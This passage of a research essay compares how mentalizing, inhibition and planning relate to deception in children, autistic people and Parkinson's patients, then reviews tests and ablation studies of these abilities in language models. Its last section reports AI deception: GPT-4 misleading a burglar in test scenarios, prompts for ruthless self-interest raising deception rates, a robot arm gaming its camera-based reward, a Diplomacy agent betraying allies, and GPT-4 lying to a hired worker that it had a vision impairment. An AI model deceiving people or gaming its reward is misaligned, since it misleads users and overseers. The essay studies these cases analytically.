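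So executive function seems to help children learn to mentalize, but it is not enough on its own. It is less certain whether it is strictly necessary. Symeonidou and colleagues found no child who mentalized without inhibition, but the boys with ADHD whom Charman and colleagues tested mentalized normally despite weak inhibition, though the inhibition they had may have been enough.

### Whether adults still need the support

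If executive function is only scaffolding for learning to mentalize, like the wooden frame in Davies's example of the stone arch, the link should weaken by adulthood. Di Tella, Ardito and colleagues (2020), in *On the (lack of) association between theory of mind and executive functions*, tested 81 healthy young adults, 78 of them students. They used Reading the Mind in the Eyes and the Strange Stories, along with the Tower of London and several other tests. These are the correlations:

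| | Eyes test | Stories about minds | Stories about physical events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of London | −0.11 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Trail Making, part B (time taken) | −0.13 | −0.26 | −0.05 |
| Repeating digits backwards | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Word fluency | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

None of the four executive tests was significantly related to either mentalizing test. Di Tella and colleagues treat the Tower of London as a measure of inhibition, but it is also the only one of the four that tests planning. Its strongest correlation was with the stories about physical events, so any link between planning and understanding stories did not seem to be specific to minds.

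These results still do not rule out an association. With 81 people, the correlation of 0.19 between Tower of London scores and scores on the stories about minds is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.39. People who were slower on the Trail Making test tended to do worse on the same stories, though this result narrowly missed the stricter cutoff the researchers used because they ran several comparisons. University students also vary less than adults in general, which weakens correlations. Di Tella and colleagues cite another study of healthy adults in which Strange Stories scores were related to a combined executive score.

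The average correlation is 0.38 in preschoolers, while most correlations in the adult table are close to zero. This decline with age is suggestive, but adults also take different tests. A task that strains a four-year-old's inhibition may demand little of a student's, so the correlation could shrink even if adults still used inhibition whenever they reasoned about beliefs.

Patients provide a better test, because brain damage can impair executive function after a person has learned to mentalize. G.T., J.S. and C.L.A., who could still explain stories about minds, fit the scaffolding idea. The Parkinson's patients with executive deficits fit it less well. WBA's errors suggest that adults still need inhibition to set aside their own perspective on some tests, though they may no longer need executive function to help them learn what a belief is.

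Executive function may also contribute less in childhood than the scaffolding idea implies. Di Tella and colleagues describe brain-scan studies of three- and four-year-olds in which success on false-belief tests correlated with white-matter changes in regions associated with mentalizing. These changes were independent of the children's executive function. A child's brain may therefore need to develop in other ways before practice in self-control can help the child understand beliefs.

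It is unclear whether early planning helps children develop mentalizing at all. Osterhaus and colleagues gave four-year-olds the Truck Loading test, and Devine, White and colleagues gave six-year-olds the Tower of London, but both teams combined the results with other executive scores. Their analyses therefore cannot show whether early planning by itself predicts later mentalizing.

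## What deception needs from each ability

Deception is different from mentalizing. A person can know exactly what a friend believes without wanting to mislead them, or mislead them out of habit without considering what they believe. Lying also takes several abilities besides mentalizing. *The guilty brain* (Mameli, Scarpazza and colleagues, 2016) lists deciding to lie, withholding the truth, making up the lie and monitoring whether the other person believes it. Detecting someone else's lies, as in the coin game that Stuss and colleagues gave their patients, is another skill.

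### The parts of a lie

Suppose Leo eats the cake his sister was saving. His father comes home and asks what happened to it, and Leo says the dog ate it.

| Part of the lie | What Leo does | Ability it mainly draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Form a goal | Decides to avoid the blame | None of the three in particular |
| Model what the listener believes | Realises that his father was out and doesn't know who ate the cake | Mentalizing |
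| Choose a false signal | Blames the dog, because his father will find that believable | Mentalizing and a little planning |
| Hold back the truth | Stops himself saying "I did" | Inhibition |
| Keep later statements consistent | Explains why the plate is in the sink, and tells his mother the same story | Mentalizing, inhibition and planning |

Leo also needs working memory throughout. *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* adds that a liar has to control their face and body.

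Most of the planning comes in the last row. To blame the dog, Leo only has to compare a few possible answers. To keep the story going, he has to foresee what his parents will ask, perhaps move the plate to the floor before they see it, and remember what he has told each of them.

A learned trick can mislead people without most of these parts. A child who has found that pointing to the wrong cup wins sweets may keep doing it without any idea of what the other player believes. This looks like deception from outside, but strictly it isn't, because the child isn't trying to give anyone a false belief. In a one-off lie, the liar chooses the false signal for its effect on what the listener believes. To sustain a deception, the liar also has to keep it believable as new questions and facts come up.

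Bagnall, Russell and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, reviewed 28 studies with 641 autistic participants, including two training studies. In one, three young autistic people with an intellectual disability and little speech learned to play the penny-hiding game more deceptively. In this game, a player hides a coin in one hand and an opponent guesses which. In the other study, three autistic children learned within a few sessions to tell polite lies about unwelcome presents, with a sincere tone and a suitable expression. They could then do this with adults who had not trained them, but the situation was identical. Bagnall and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether such training improves children's understanding or only their behaviour.

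### Two explanations of the same failure

In 1992 the psychologists Beate Sodian and Uta Frith compared how well children could keep a reward from a rival by physical sabotage and by deception, which meant lying or pointing to the wrong place. Autistic children were good at sabotage but generally worse than typical children at deception. Most autistic children with the verbal ability of a four- or five-year-old failed the deception task, which most typical four-year-olds passed. Three of the five autistic children with a verbal age between 7 and 12 passed it.

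Sodian and Frith concluded that the problem was mentalizing. They took the children's success at sabotage to show that the children understood the game and could control their actions. Once the researchers took false-belief scores into account, neither diagnosis nor verbal ability predicted who could deceive.

James Russell's windows task (1991) suggests a different explanation. A sweet is in one of two boxes, which have windows that only the child can see through. The opponent takes whichever box the child points to, so the child has to point to the empty box to win the sweet. Samuels and colleagues (1996) note in *Strategic Game Playing in Children Through the Windows Task* that three-year-olds consistently failed, unlike older children. Autistic participants also did badly, and many kept pointing to the box with the sweet trial after trial.

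A child who knew nothing about other people's beliefs could still learn by trial and error that pointing to the empty box wins the sweet. Children who keep pointing to the sweet, even though they lose it every time, seem unable to hold back that response. In 1993, Hughes and Russell tested this by removing the opponent, so that pointing to the empty box no longer deceived anybody. Autistic participants did no better than when there was an opponent.

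| Task | Must change someone's belief | Must hold back an obvious response | Autistic participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | No | Probably not | Did well |
| Lying or pointing to the wrong place | Yes | Yes | Did badly |
| Windows task without an opponent | No | Yes | Did badly |

Weak inhibition could explain all three results, including the last one, which poor mentalizing can't explain. Sabotage may require less self-control than Sodian and Frith assumed, since a child who physically blocks a rival doesn't have to suppress the habit of pointing to what they want.

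But weak inhibition poorly explains how autistic people play the penny-hiding game. In *Out of sight or out of mind*, Baron-Cohen (1992) found that they enjoyed the game and kept the coin out of sight, but did not treat it as a game of hiding information. In studies of the game, some autistic players gave the answer away by leaving the empty hand open or by letting the opponent see them pass the coin from one hand to the other. Closing an empty hand hardly requires holding back a strong response. In Baron-Cohen's study, the ability to deceive also correlated highly with performance on a false-belief test.

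Russell, Saltmarsh and Hill (1999), in *What Do Executive Factors Contribute to the Failure on False Belief Tasks*, tried to extend the inhibition explanation to false-belief tests. A child and a puppet raced to complete a jigsaw of a frog. Each needed a red card to win the frog's head and then a blue card to win its eyes. The experimenters stacked the pack so that the child got a red card first, and then asked which colour the puppet wanted now. The right answer was red, but by then the child wanted blue. The 32 autistic children had significant difficulty with this question, although it did not involve false beliefs. The researchers argue that both this task and false-belief tests are hard because the child has to set aside their own current state of mind. However, working out what someone *wants* is also part of mentalizing, so the result counts against a problem with beliefs alone but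 not against a broader problem with mentalizing.

A later version of the windows task left the dispute unresolved. Russell, Hala and Hill (2003), in *The automated windows task*, call the task a hybrid of an executive test and a mentalizing test. In their simplified version, autistic children did no worse than other children with learning difficulties, and having an opponent made no difference. This version may have been too easy to reveal poor mentalizing or weak inhibition. Both probably cause failures, in proportions that vary with the game and the child.

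### Deceiving without predicting the result

Bagnall and colleagues describe a study in which 14 autistic adolescents and adults hid an object from an opponent, then had to lay a false trail or wipe out the tracks, and lie about where the object was. Six of them (43%) managed this, compared with 15 of 16 typical children. Only two of those six could say where the opponent would look, compared with 12 of the 15 typical children who had succeeded.

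The other four had misled their opponent without being able to predict what he would do. They may simply have known that people follow footprints, a rule a person can use without considering what anybody believes. If so, some of what an observer would judge to be successful deception does not require full mentalizing.

*The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* takes the opposite view, that people need a theory of mind for any kind of dishonesty, because a liar must work out what the other person already knows and expects to hear. Someone who holds this view could reply that the four did understand the opponent's belief but, like WBA, could not resist naming the true hiding place. The researchers thought this less likely because the false footprints were a visible clue to the right answer.

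The study was also very small, and another gave a less striking result. In 2000 Tammy Pilowsky and her colleagues found that ten of 12 autistic participants deceived their opponent, and seven of those ten correctly predicted where he would look. Across the two studies, seven of the 16 successful deceivers failed to predict the effect of their deception. This makes the possibility worth taking seriously, but some of them may have failed the question for other reasons, as people do on any false-belief test.

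A 2019 study that Bagnall and colleagues cite also suggests that deception depends only partly on mentalizing. Autistic children with better false-belief understanding tried to deceive an opponent more often (correlation 0.46), but false-belief scores accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in these attempts. Working memory correlated more strongly with the attempts (0.62), and inhibition was not significantly related to them. False-belief scores did not predict whether the same children lied about looking at something forbidden.

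### Teaching honest children to lie

Unlike correlations, an experiment can show whether learning to mentalize makes children deceptive. Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, worked with 42 three-year-olds who had never lied in a hiding game. The Association for Psychological Science describes the method in *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*. A child hid a sweet under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and took whatever was under the cup the child pointed to. All 42 children had pointed to the right cup in each of ten rounds, losing the sweet every time.

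The researchers randomly assigned these children to two groups and gave each group six training sessions, one every other day. One group learned about mental states, partly by practising false-belief tests, while the other did exercises about quantities. Afterwards, the children who had learned about mental states were more likely to lie in the hiding game, and the difference lasted at least a month.

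Both groups had the same chance to learn by trial and error that pointing to the empty cup wins the sweet, so such learning does not explain the difference between them. As far as the published descriptions show, the training never mentioned lying, and the children applied it to a new problem. This is good evidence that better mentalizing can lead a child to start lying. It is weaker evidence that a child *must* mentalize well to lie, because other children may start in other ways. The game required no planning beyond choosing a cup.

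Which part of mentalizing matters is less clear. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (2021), Zhao, Shang and colleagues tested 97 children three times, about four months apart, starting just before they turned four. Children made more progress in lying if they understood that people want different things and that someone who has not seen something does not know about it. Children with better inhibition also made more progress. Neither false-belief understanding nor working memory predicted progress. To tell a first lie, a child may only need to know that the listener is ignorant. The training by Ding and colleagues taught children about ignorance as well as false beliefs, so the two studies are compatible.

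In Fisher and Happé's study, autistic children trained in mentalizing or executive function also did better in a deception game than those who had no training. But neither kind of training had improved executive function scores, so this result does not show that deception depends on executive function.

### How strongly lying is linked to each ability

Children's lying correlates only weakly with mentalizing and executive function. Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, pooled 81 studies of 7,826 children and found an average correlation of 0.23 between lying and mentalizing. Sai, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children*, pooled 47 papers and found correlations with lying of 0.17 for mentalizing and 0.13 for executive function. On these figures, mentalizing accounts for 3% to 5% of the variation in lying, and executive function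 for about 2%.

One reason is that a child who can lie may not want to. Lee and Imuta found that theory of mind was most weakly linked to lies that children told spontaneously, where the wish to lie matters most, and most strongly linked to keeping up a lie. Sai and colleagues found that executive function was also more closely related to keeping up lies than to telling them in the first place.

Experiments on peeking show why the second step is harder. The researcher leaves a child alone with an object the child must not look at, then asks whether the child looked and what the object was. A child who looked and denied it has to answer the second question by pretending not to know. In one such study, 14 of 15 autistic children lied about having looked, but only one of 14 pretended not to know what the object was. In another, eight of 16 children lied, and five of the eight kept up the lie.

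Many autistic children could therefore say a simple "no" but gave themselves away a moment later. To feign ignorance, a child must work out what someone who had not looked would say, and must keep from naming the object. In the first of these studies, typical children who understood second-order beliefs were better at this than those who did not, but this was not true of the autistic children. Autistic children kept up the lie less well than typical children in three studies and equally well in a fourth.

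### Parkinson's patients who find lying hard

People with Parkinson's disease have long had a reputation for honesty. In *Do parkinsonian patients have trouble telling lies?*, Abe, Fujii and colleagues (2009) asked whether they are honest by choice or have trouble lying. In a laboratory task, 32 patients had more difficulty giving deceptive answers than 20 healthy people did. In brain scans, this difficulty was associated with low metabolism in parts of the prefrontal cortex.

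The researchers told people when to lie, so nobody had to form the goal of lying. The patients more likely had trouble holding back the truth or producing a false answer, which would fit their executive problems. But poor mentalizing could also have contributed in some patients. *Are dopaminergic pathways involved in theory of mind?* (Péron, Vicente and colleagues, 2009) found that mentalizing was normal early in the disease and impaired later.

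Studies that instruct patients to lie can't show whether they are also less tempted to lie. Abe, Kawasaki and colleagues (2018), in *Do Patients With Parkinson’s Disease Exhibit Reduced Cheating Behavior?*, gave another 32 patients and 20 healthy people a chance to cheat. On each of 20 trials, people privately guessed which side of a screen a star would appear on, watched it appear, and then reported whether they had guessed correctly. Those who reported doing better than the average of past participants could get a book token worth about five dollars.

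Honest people should report being right about half the time. The healthy group reported being right 63% of the time and the patients 52%. Among the patients, cheating was not clearly related to scores on a short test of frontal-lobe function (a correlation of −0.12). With only 32 patients, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.24, so executive problems may still have mattered. Abe and colleagues suggest that the disease makes rewards less tempting, though medication may also have played a part. Saying "yes, I was right" takes very little control, so a lack of motive to lie is a plausible reason for the patients' honesty.

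### Short lies and long ones

Only one study in the review by Bagnall and colleagues linked deception to planning in particular. In that study, autistic children gave false yes-or-no answers to mislead a computer about where an object was. They were as accurate as typical children but slower. Those who planned better answered faster, but no more accurately. On this evidence, poor planning may slow a simple lie without preventing it. But a computer has no beliefs, so the children may have been using a trick rather than reasoning about beliefs.

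The other games and the peeking experiments also require very few steps. Telling a one-off lie therefore seems largely separable from planning, though not from mentalizing or inhibition. G.T. planned badly but understood a double bluff, so she might well have been able to think of a convincing lie herself, though nobody tested this.

The evidence that long deceptions require planning is indirect. When researchers measure how well children maintain a lie, they usually ask a follow-up question or two in the same session. The children don't have to keep a story straight for weeks, prepare false evidence or tell different things to different people. The main argument is that a long deception requires the liar to switch between tasks unprompted, as in the Six Elements test. G.T. would probably have failed at this, though her poor memory alone might have given her away. B.M. had the planning ability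 to prepare an elaborate deception, but he might not have noticed when his victim began to suspect him.

How much planning a lie needs depends more on how much the liar has to adjust it than on how long it lasts. Someone who answers every question with "I don't remember" can keep that up for years with hardly any planning. Leo's story about the dog needs more, because as soon as his father finds the plate in the sink, Leo has to explain how it got there.

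## Whether these abilities separate in language models

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Its developers then usually train it further to follow instructions. Researchers can give the model the same false-belief stories they give children. They can also switch off parts of it and see which abilities fail, a method called ablation. This lets them look for dissociations like those of B.M. and G.T. without relying on naturally occurring brain damage.

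### Scores on mentalizing and planning tests

A model may have met the Sally-Anne story many times during training, so a correct answer could come from memory. To avoid this, the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested models on forty newly written false-belief tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do, according to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

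New stories can still follow a familiar pattern. In one classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", doesn't look inside, and believes the label. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so anyone could see the popcorn. In many such examples GPT-3.5, an earlier model, passed the original task and failed the altered one, as if people in these stories were always mistaken. We would not say that a child who answered this way understood beliefs.

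Those results are now out of date. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) concludes that models become more robust on such tests when they reason before answering. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), the leading models now often pass short tests like Sally-Anne but still do worse than people on harder ones with more characters, longer chains of events and more dialogue. The studies it cites for this gap date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

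The harder tests have the same weakness as second-order stories for children, because they give the model a lot to keep track of. *Algorithmic Primitives* describes a system that parses the story and records what was where for the model, which raised scores substantially. Some of the errors therefore came from losing track of the story, and only those that remain are good evidence of trouble reasoning about beliefs.

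Models learned to plan later. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) notes that several recent studies had argued that language models could not plan, then reports a sharp change. The researchers used problems from the International Planning Competition, a contest for specialised planning programs. Each problem requires finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal, as in the Tower of London but on a much larger scale. On the standard problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best specialised planners and GPT-5 was competitive with them. The models produced valid plans of several hundred steps.

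Memorised answers are a worry here too, so researchers disguise some problems. One example is Mystery Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in which unrelated words replace the usual names for the moves. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) used it along with three other sets of problems, one of them also disguised. These are the results for three models working without help:

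| Model | Average success | Standard deviation across the four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 97% | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 23 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 75% | 15 |

Gemini-3-flash could hardly have done this by recognizing familiar wording. GPT-5-mini's success on one set was a poor predictor of its success on another. GPT-5.4, a larger model, did much worse alone than when the researchers had it use a formal planning language, with which it scored 100% on three of the four sets.

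*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) argues that language models have two distinct planning abilities. Its evidence comes from a benchmark with 13 kinds of planning problem and eight kinds of question, some about single actions and others about whole plans. Bocchi and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their two stroke patients. A model's score on one planning test may therefore be a poor measure of its planning in general.

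All these puzzles also change only when the model makes a move, and nobody tries to stop it. Planning several hundred steps in such a puzzle is impressive, but strategic competence also requires accounting for how others will respond.

In 2023, GPT-4 had a profile a little like G.T.'s. It did well on simple mentalizing tests when researchers thought language models planned badly. The specialised planners are an extreme case of the opposite profile. They can find long plans but cannot answer any question about Sally, so AI systems clearly can plan without mentalizing.

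The gap between planning and mentalizing in language models has largely closed on the standard tests and may have reversed on harder ones. But it is hard to say which ability is now ahead, because researchers compare the models' planning with that of specialised programs and their mentalizing with that of people. The results also come from different studies of different models, so they cannot show the crossover that Shallice looked for in patients.

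### One general factor

A model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. Researchers use factor analysis to estimate how much of the variation in scores a single underlying quantity could account for. They call this quantity a general factor, after the one psychologists find in human intelligence tests.

Ilić and Gignac (2023) published an early analysis, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Two more recent ones are *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which found the strongest factor in the smallest sample.

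| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance the general factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In people, the general factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance, so a single factor explains even more in language models than in humans, at least on these tests. The 90% figure is probably inflated because the five tests are so alike. Two are about mathematics, two are mostly about academic knowledge, one is about writing code, and none measures mentalizing or planning.

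The models also vary widely in size. Pooling them is like pooling children aged three to ten, since the older children do better at almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that found several factors, including comprehension and reasoning, which correlated at 0.51. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so size accounted for about half the variation in it. Adjusting for size and training might weaken the general factor, as adjusting for age and ability weakened Pellicano's correlations in children.

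A general factor counts strongly against statistical independence, since one score helps to predict another. It says much less about separability. Suppose that all five tests in the smallest analysis correlated equally. Then

share of variance explained = (1 + 4 × correlation) / 5

A share of 90% implies a correlation of about 0.88 between any two tests. Even so, if scores are normally distributed, about one model in 22 would score at least one standard deviation higher on one test than on the other. Larger mismatches would be very rare, but a rare case can be enough to show that two abilities are separable, as B.M.'s case did for humans, who also have a general factor.

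The factor also doesn't show that a single mechanism inside the model produces all these abilities. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical, not cognitive. Separate mechanisms could improve together, just as a factory that doubled its budget might make better cars and better bicycles on separate production lines.

The general pattern has exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost no correlation (0.04) between models' scores on writing code and their scores on a hard test of general knowledge. But some correlations in that analysis come from as few as five models. If this is one of them, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.89.

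In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 48 models on mentalizing and on pragmatics, the ability to work out what speakers mean when they don't say it literally. Scores on the two abilities correlated at 0.68 across the models. After the researchers controlled for a model's size and type of training, its mentalizing score predicted its pragmatics score better than its general language score did. This suggests that the link between these social abilities isn't explained by model size alone. The researchers did not test planning, so we don't know whether it would have predicted pragmatics just as well.

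### Switching off parts of a model

Correlations cannot show whether one ability would survive the loss of the other, but ablation, which means switching off parts of a model, can. Choosing which parts to switch off is difficult. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method from brain imaging. To find units involved in mentalizing, they gave ten models ten stories about false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs, maps or signs, and picked the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the two sets. To find units involved in demanding reasoning, they compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. They then switched off each group of units and compared the damage with that from switching off the same number of random units.

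Losing the mentalizing units especially harmed answers about false beliefs in four of the ten models, and losing the reasoning units especially harmed answers to difficult maths problems in three. The method worked much better for language, where it found essential units in every model. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that none of the models had more than 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so larger models might be more specialised.

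A double dissociation also requires testing whether mentalizing survives the loss of the reasoning units, and whether reasoning survives the loss of the mentalizing units. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tried the first of these in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using models of up to 90 billion parameters. On all three of their mentalizing tests, switching off the arithmetic units hurt performance more than switching off the mentalizing units.

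This could mean that mentalizing in these models depends on general reasoning, or that the method picked the wrong units. Another result suggests the latter, because switching off the units that had responded *least* to arithmetic hurt maths performance more than switching off those that had responded most. Jamaa and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably identify the units that matter.

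AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, divided the layers of a language model into four modules and trained them to specialise, including one for logic and one for social reasoning. Switching off a module greatly lowered scores on tasks that needed it. According to the project's website, removing the module least relevant to a task, such as the social one for maths, improved scores. The model performed as well as comparable models or better, so engineers can build a capable system in which these abilities are partly separate.

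The researchers then applied the imaging method to this model, where they already knew the right answer. According to a summary, the arithmetic comparison mainly picked out the logic module, as it should, but the false-belief comparison missed the social module. The researchers attribute the miss to the small number of stories. If the method can miss a social module that was built in on purpose, its failures in ordinary models are weak evidence that those models have no specialised social units.

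The false-belief comparison may also be too subtle. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in another model, units for demanding reasoning responded about half a standard deviation more strongly to their preferred stories than to the others. For the mentalizing units, the difference was only 0.15 standard deviations. Psychologists pair stories about false beliefs with stories about false photographs because they have much in common, but this similarity leaves little difference for the method to detect.

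In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied individual parameters instead of units. They estimated which parameters mattered most for false-belief tasks, excluded those that were also among the most important for predicting ordinary text, and replaced the remaining ones with an average value. In Llama 3-8B, changing a few thousandths of a percent of the parameters lowered the average mentalizing score from 62% to 49%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell from 67% to 43%. Changing random parameters had no such effect.

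These drops are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers tried many amounts of damage for each model and reported the one that hurt mentalizing most. The averages also obscure opposite changes in one version of Llama 3-8B. After the damage, its score for predicting a person's belief rose from 88% to 96% when the person had only read a misleading label, but fell from 41% to 17% when the person had opened the container and looked. The damaged model seems to have made Ullman's mistake more often, treating people as wrong even when they could see the truth.

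The damage also made models worse at copying out a passage of text, and most did worse on a broad test of academic knowledge. Wu and colleagues trace this to how many models keep track of word position. Jamba does this differently, and the same procedure did not lower its mentalizing score. One of the researchers told Neuroscience News that he hoped models could learn to activate only the parameters needed for a specific task, but the parameters they found seem to serve reading in general, which makes them more like G.T.'s memory than a faculty for understanding minds.

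Tsvilodub and colleagues ran into a similar problem with 20 models. They wrote many more stories for locating the mentalizing units, then compared the effect of removing those units with the effect of removing the units that had responded least. Removing the mentalizing units hurt mentalizing and pragmatics more, but the difference was small, since removing the control units did roughly three quarters as much harm. Removing the mentalizing units also hurt entity tracking, the ability to remember which object is where, about as much as it hurt mentalizing and pragmatics. So a model that fails a false-belief test after ablation may have lost track of where the object is.

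### The best evidence for separate parts

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used a better way of finding the important neurons and checked for damage in both directions. It tested six models, with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

Each question came in two versions with different correct answers. For example, the sentence "The keys on the table" continues with "are", while "The key on the table" continues with "is". The researchers then scored every neuron:

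score = (activity in the original − activity in the alternative) × effect of that activity on the answer

Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each extra unit of activity raises the model's preference for "are" by 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that doesn't affect the verb gets a score of zero, even if it responds very differently to the two words. This is an advantage over the imaging method, which measures only how strongly a unit responds.

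Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task. While the model performed a different task, they replaced those neurons' activity with their activity from the alternative version of that task, then measured how many percentage points accuracy fell.

| Area | Own tasks, after damage to the area's own neurons | Other areas' tasks, after the same damage | Own tasks, after damage to other areas' neurons |
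|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Damaging the neurons associated with formal reasoning harmed other formal tasks about ten times as much as tasks in other areas, and damaging other neurons hardly affected formal reasoning. The researchers also checked whether the neurons were just responding to similar vocabulary, such as words for people and feelings. In GPT-2, an old model that could not do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from everything else but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other, so vocabulary alone does not seem to explain the pattern.

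The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Both differences went in the expected direction, but neither was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce differences this large about 7% of the time when the researchers damaged the social neurons, and about 15% of the time when they damaged the others. With only nine social tasks, a real difference was harder to detect. In one model, two other ways of switching off the neurons gave significant results, but they lowered social scores by less than two percentage points.

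More importantly for our question, the formal reasoning tasks covered arithmetic, logic and understanding code, none of which requires the model to choose and order steps towards a goal of its own. Most of the social tasks concerned emotions, relationships or norms. In one, the model had to say how Ali feels after winning a competition. In the task about beliefs, it had to say whether someone who sees a candle inside a bakery believes the candle is there, so it could answer from the facts without noticing that beliefs can be false. B.M. would probably have passed most of these tasks.

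The separation also depends on how much of the model the researchers damage. In Qwen2.5-32B, damaging 0.05% of the neurons lowered scores by 15 points in the targeted area and about one point in other areas. Damaging 5% lowered them by 43 and 17 points. At every level of damage, scores fell more in the targeted area than in others. This is fairly good evidence that language models have partly separate mechanisms for different kinds of reasoning, but researchers have not yet shown that mentalizing and planning are two of those kinds.

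### Deception before long plans

A model may deceive because someone gives it a goal that requires deception, because its training rewarded misleading behaviour, or, without either, while doing some other task. How early we date the first deception depends on which of these cases we count.

Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, studied the first kind. In July 2023 he tested ten models, all now long out of date. In one scenario, a burglar wants to steal an expensive object and asks which of two rooms it is in. The prompt gives the model the answer and the goal of preventing the theft. In another, the model must choose which of two boxes to label as holding the valuable object. The tests measure whether a model picks the misleading option, and Hagendorff does not claim that the models had intentions.

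There were also harder versions, in which the burglar has heard that the model plans to trick him. The model should now point to the *right* room, because the burglar will go to the other one. This is a double bluff, like the one G.T. understood. Hagendorff tested separately whether the models could predict where a person would look. GPT-4 gave the correct answer this often:

| | Rooms | Labels |
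|---|---|---|
| Predicts a trusting person | 99% | 98% |
| Deceives a trusting burglar | 98% | 100% |
| Predicts a suspicious person | 95% | 99% |
| Deceives a suspicious burglar | 12% | 62% |

GPT-4 could nearly always predict what a suspicious person would do, but it often failed to use that prediction when choosing what to say. Some autistic participants in the hiding games showed the opposite pattern, deceiving without predicting. Hagendorff noticed that models often lost track of which object was where. When he asked GPT-4 to reason step by step about what everyone knew and believed, its success with the suspicious burglar rose to 70% for the rooms and 73% for the labels. The double bluff evidently required the model to hold several facts together and work through them, as well as to mentalize.

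Models that did better on simple false-belief tasks also did better on simple deception tasks, with correlations of 0.61 for the rooms and 0.67 for the labels. With only ten models, these figures are very uncertain. We would also expect such correlations if the more advanced models were better at everything. Older models such as GPT-2 did no better than chance at deceiving the burglar.

Training can produce deception in much simpler systems. Hagendorff mentions a robot arm that learned to put its hand between a ball and the camera instead of grasping the ball, which looked like success from the camera's position. The robot could learn this without representing anyone's beliefs. He also mentions a system that learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, and ended up deceiving its allies. Its designers had combined a language model with strategic reasoning, so deception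 and strategy appeared together in that system.

The evidence on spontaneous deception from that period is weaker. Hagendorff removed the burglar and any reason to mislead, and GPT-4 and ChatGPT still chose the misleading option 17% of the time on average. Some of these choices may have been mistakes. GPT-4 almost never pointed to the wrong room (0.4%), but it put the label on the wrong box 23% of the time. When he encouraged the models to pursue their own interests ruthlessly, GPT-4's rates rose to 60% and 91%. These increases show how easily a prompt could change the models' behaviour, but deception prompted in this way should not count as spontaneous.

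*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a clearer example from tests before GPT-4's release. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, asked GPT-4 to hire someone to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. When the worker questioned its identity, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, a lie that took one message and hardly any planning. The lie served a goal that the testers had set, but GPT-4 came up with it without anyone suggesting that it should lie.

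Language models were capable of simple deception before they were capable of long-range planning. GPT-4 could mislead a trusting burglar in 2023, while plans of several hundred steps came with a later generation of models. Park and colleagues report that deception tends to increase with model size, which is consistent with deception improving along with other abilities.

The appearance of deception before long-range planning is less informative than it looks, because the tests differ so much in difficulty. Misleading the burglar takes one choice between two options. A fair comparison would be a planning problem of similar difficulty, perhaps one with two or three moves, which GPT-4 might also have solved in 2023. Likewise, a plan of several hundred steps should be compared with a deception that the model has to keep up through many questions and changes of circumstance. Hagendorff's scenarios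 end after a single answer, so they do not test whether models became capable of that kind of deception before long-range planning or only afterwards.

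## The argument from human dissociations to AI, premise by premise

GPT-4 could tell simple lies before language models could make long plans, but the tests differed too much in difficulty to show which ability comes first. An argument from the human evidence tries to settle the matter another way:

1. Mentalizing and planning are separable in humans.
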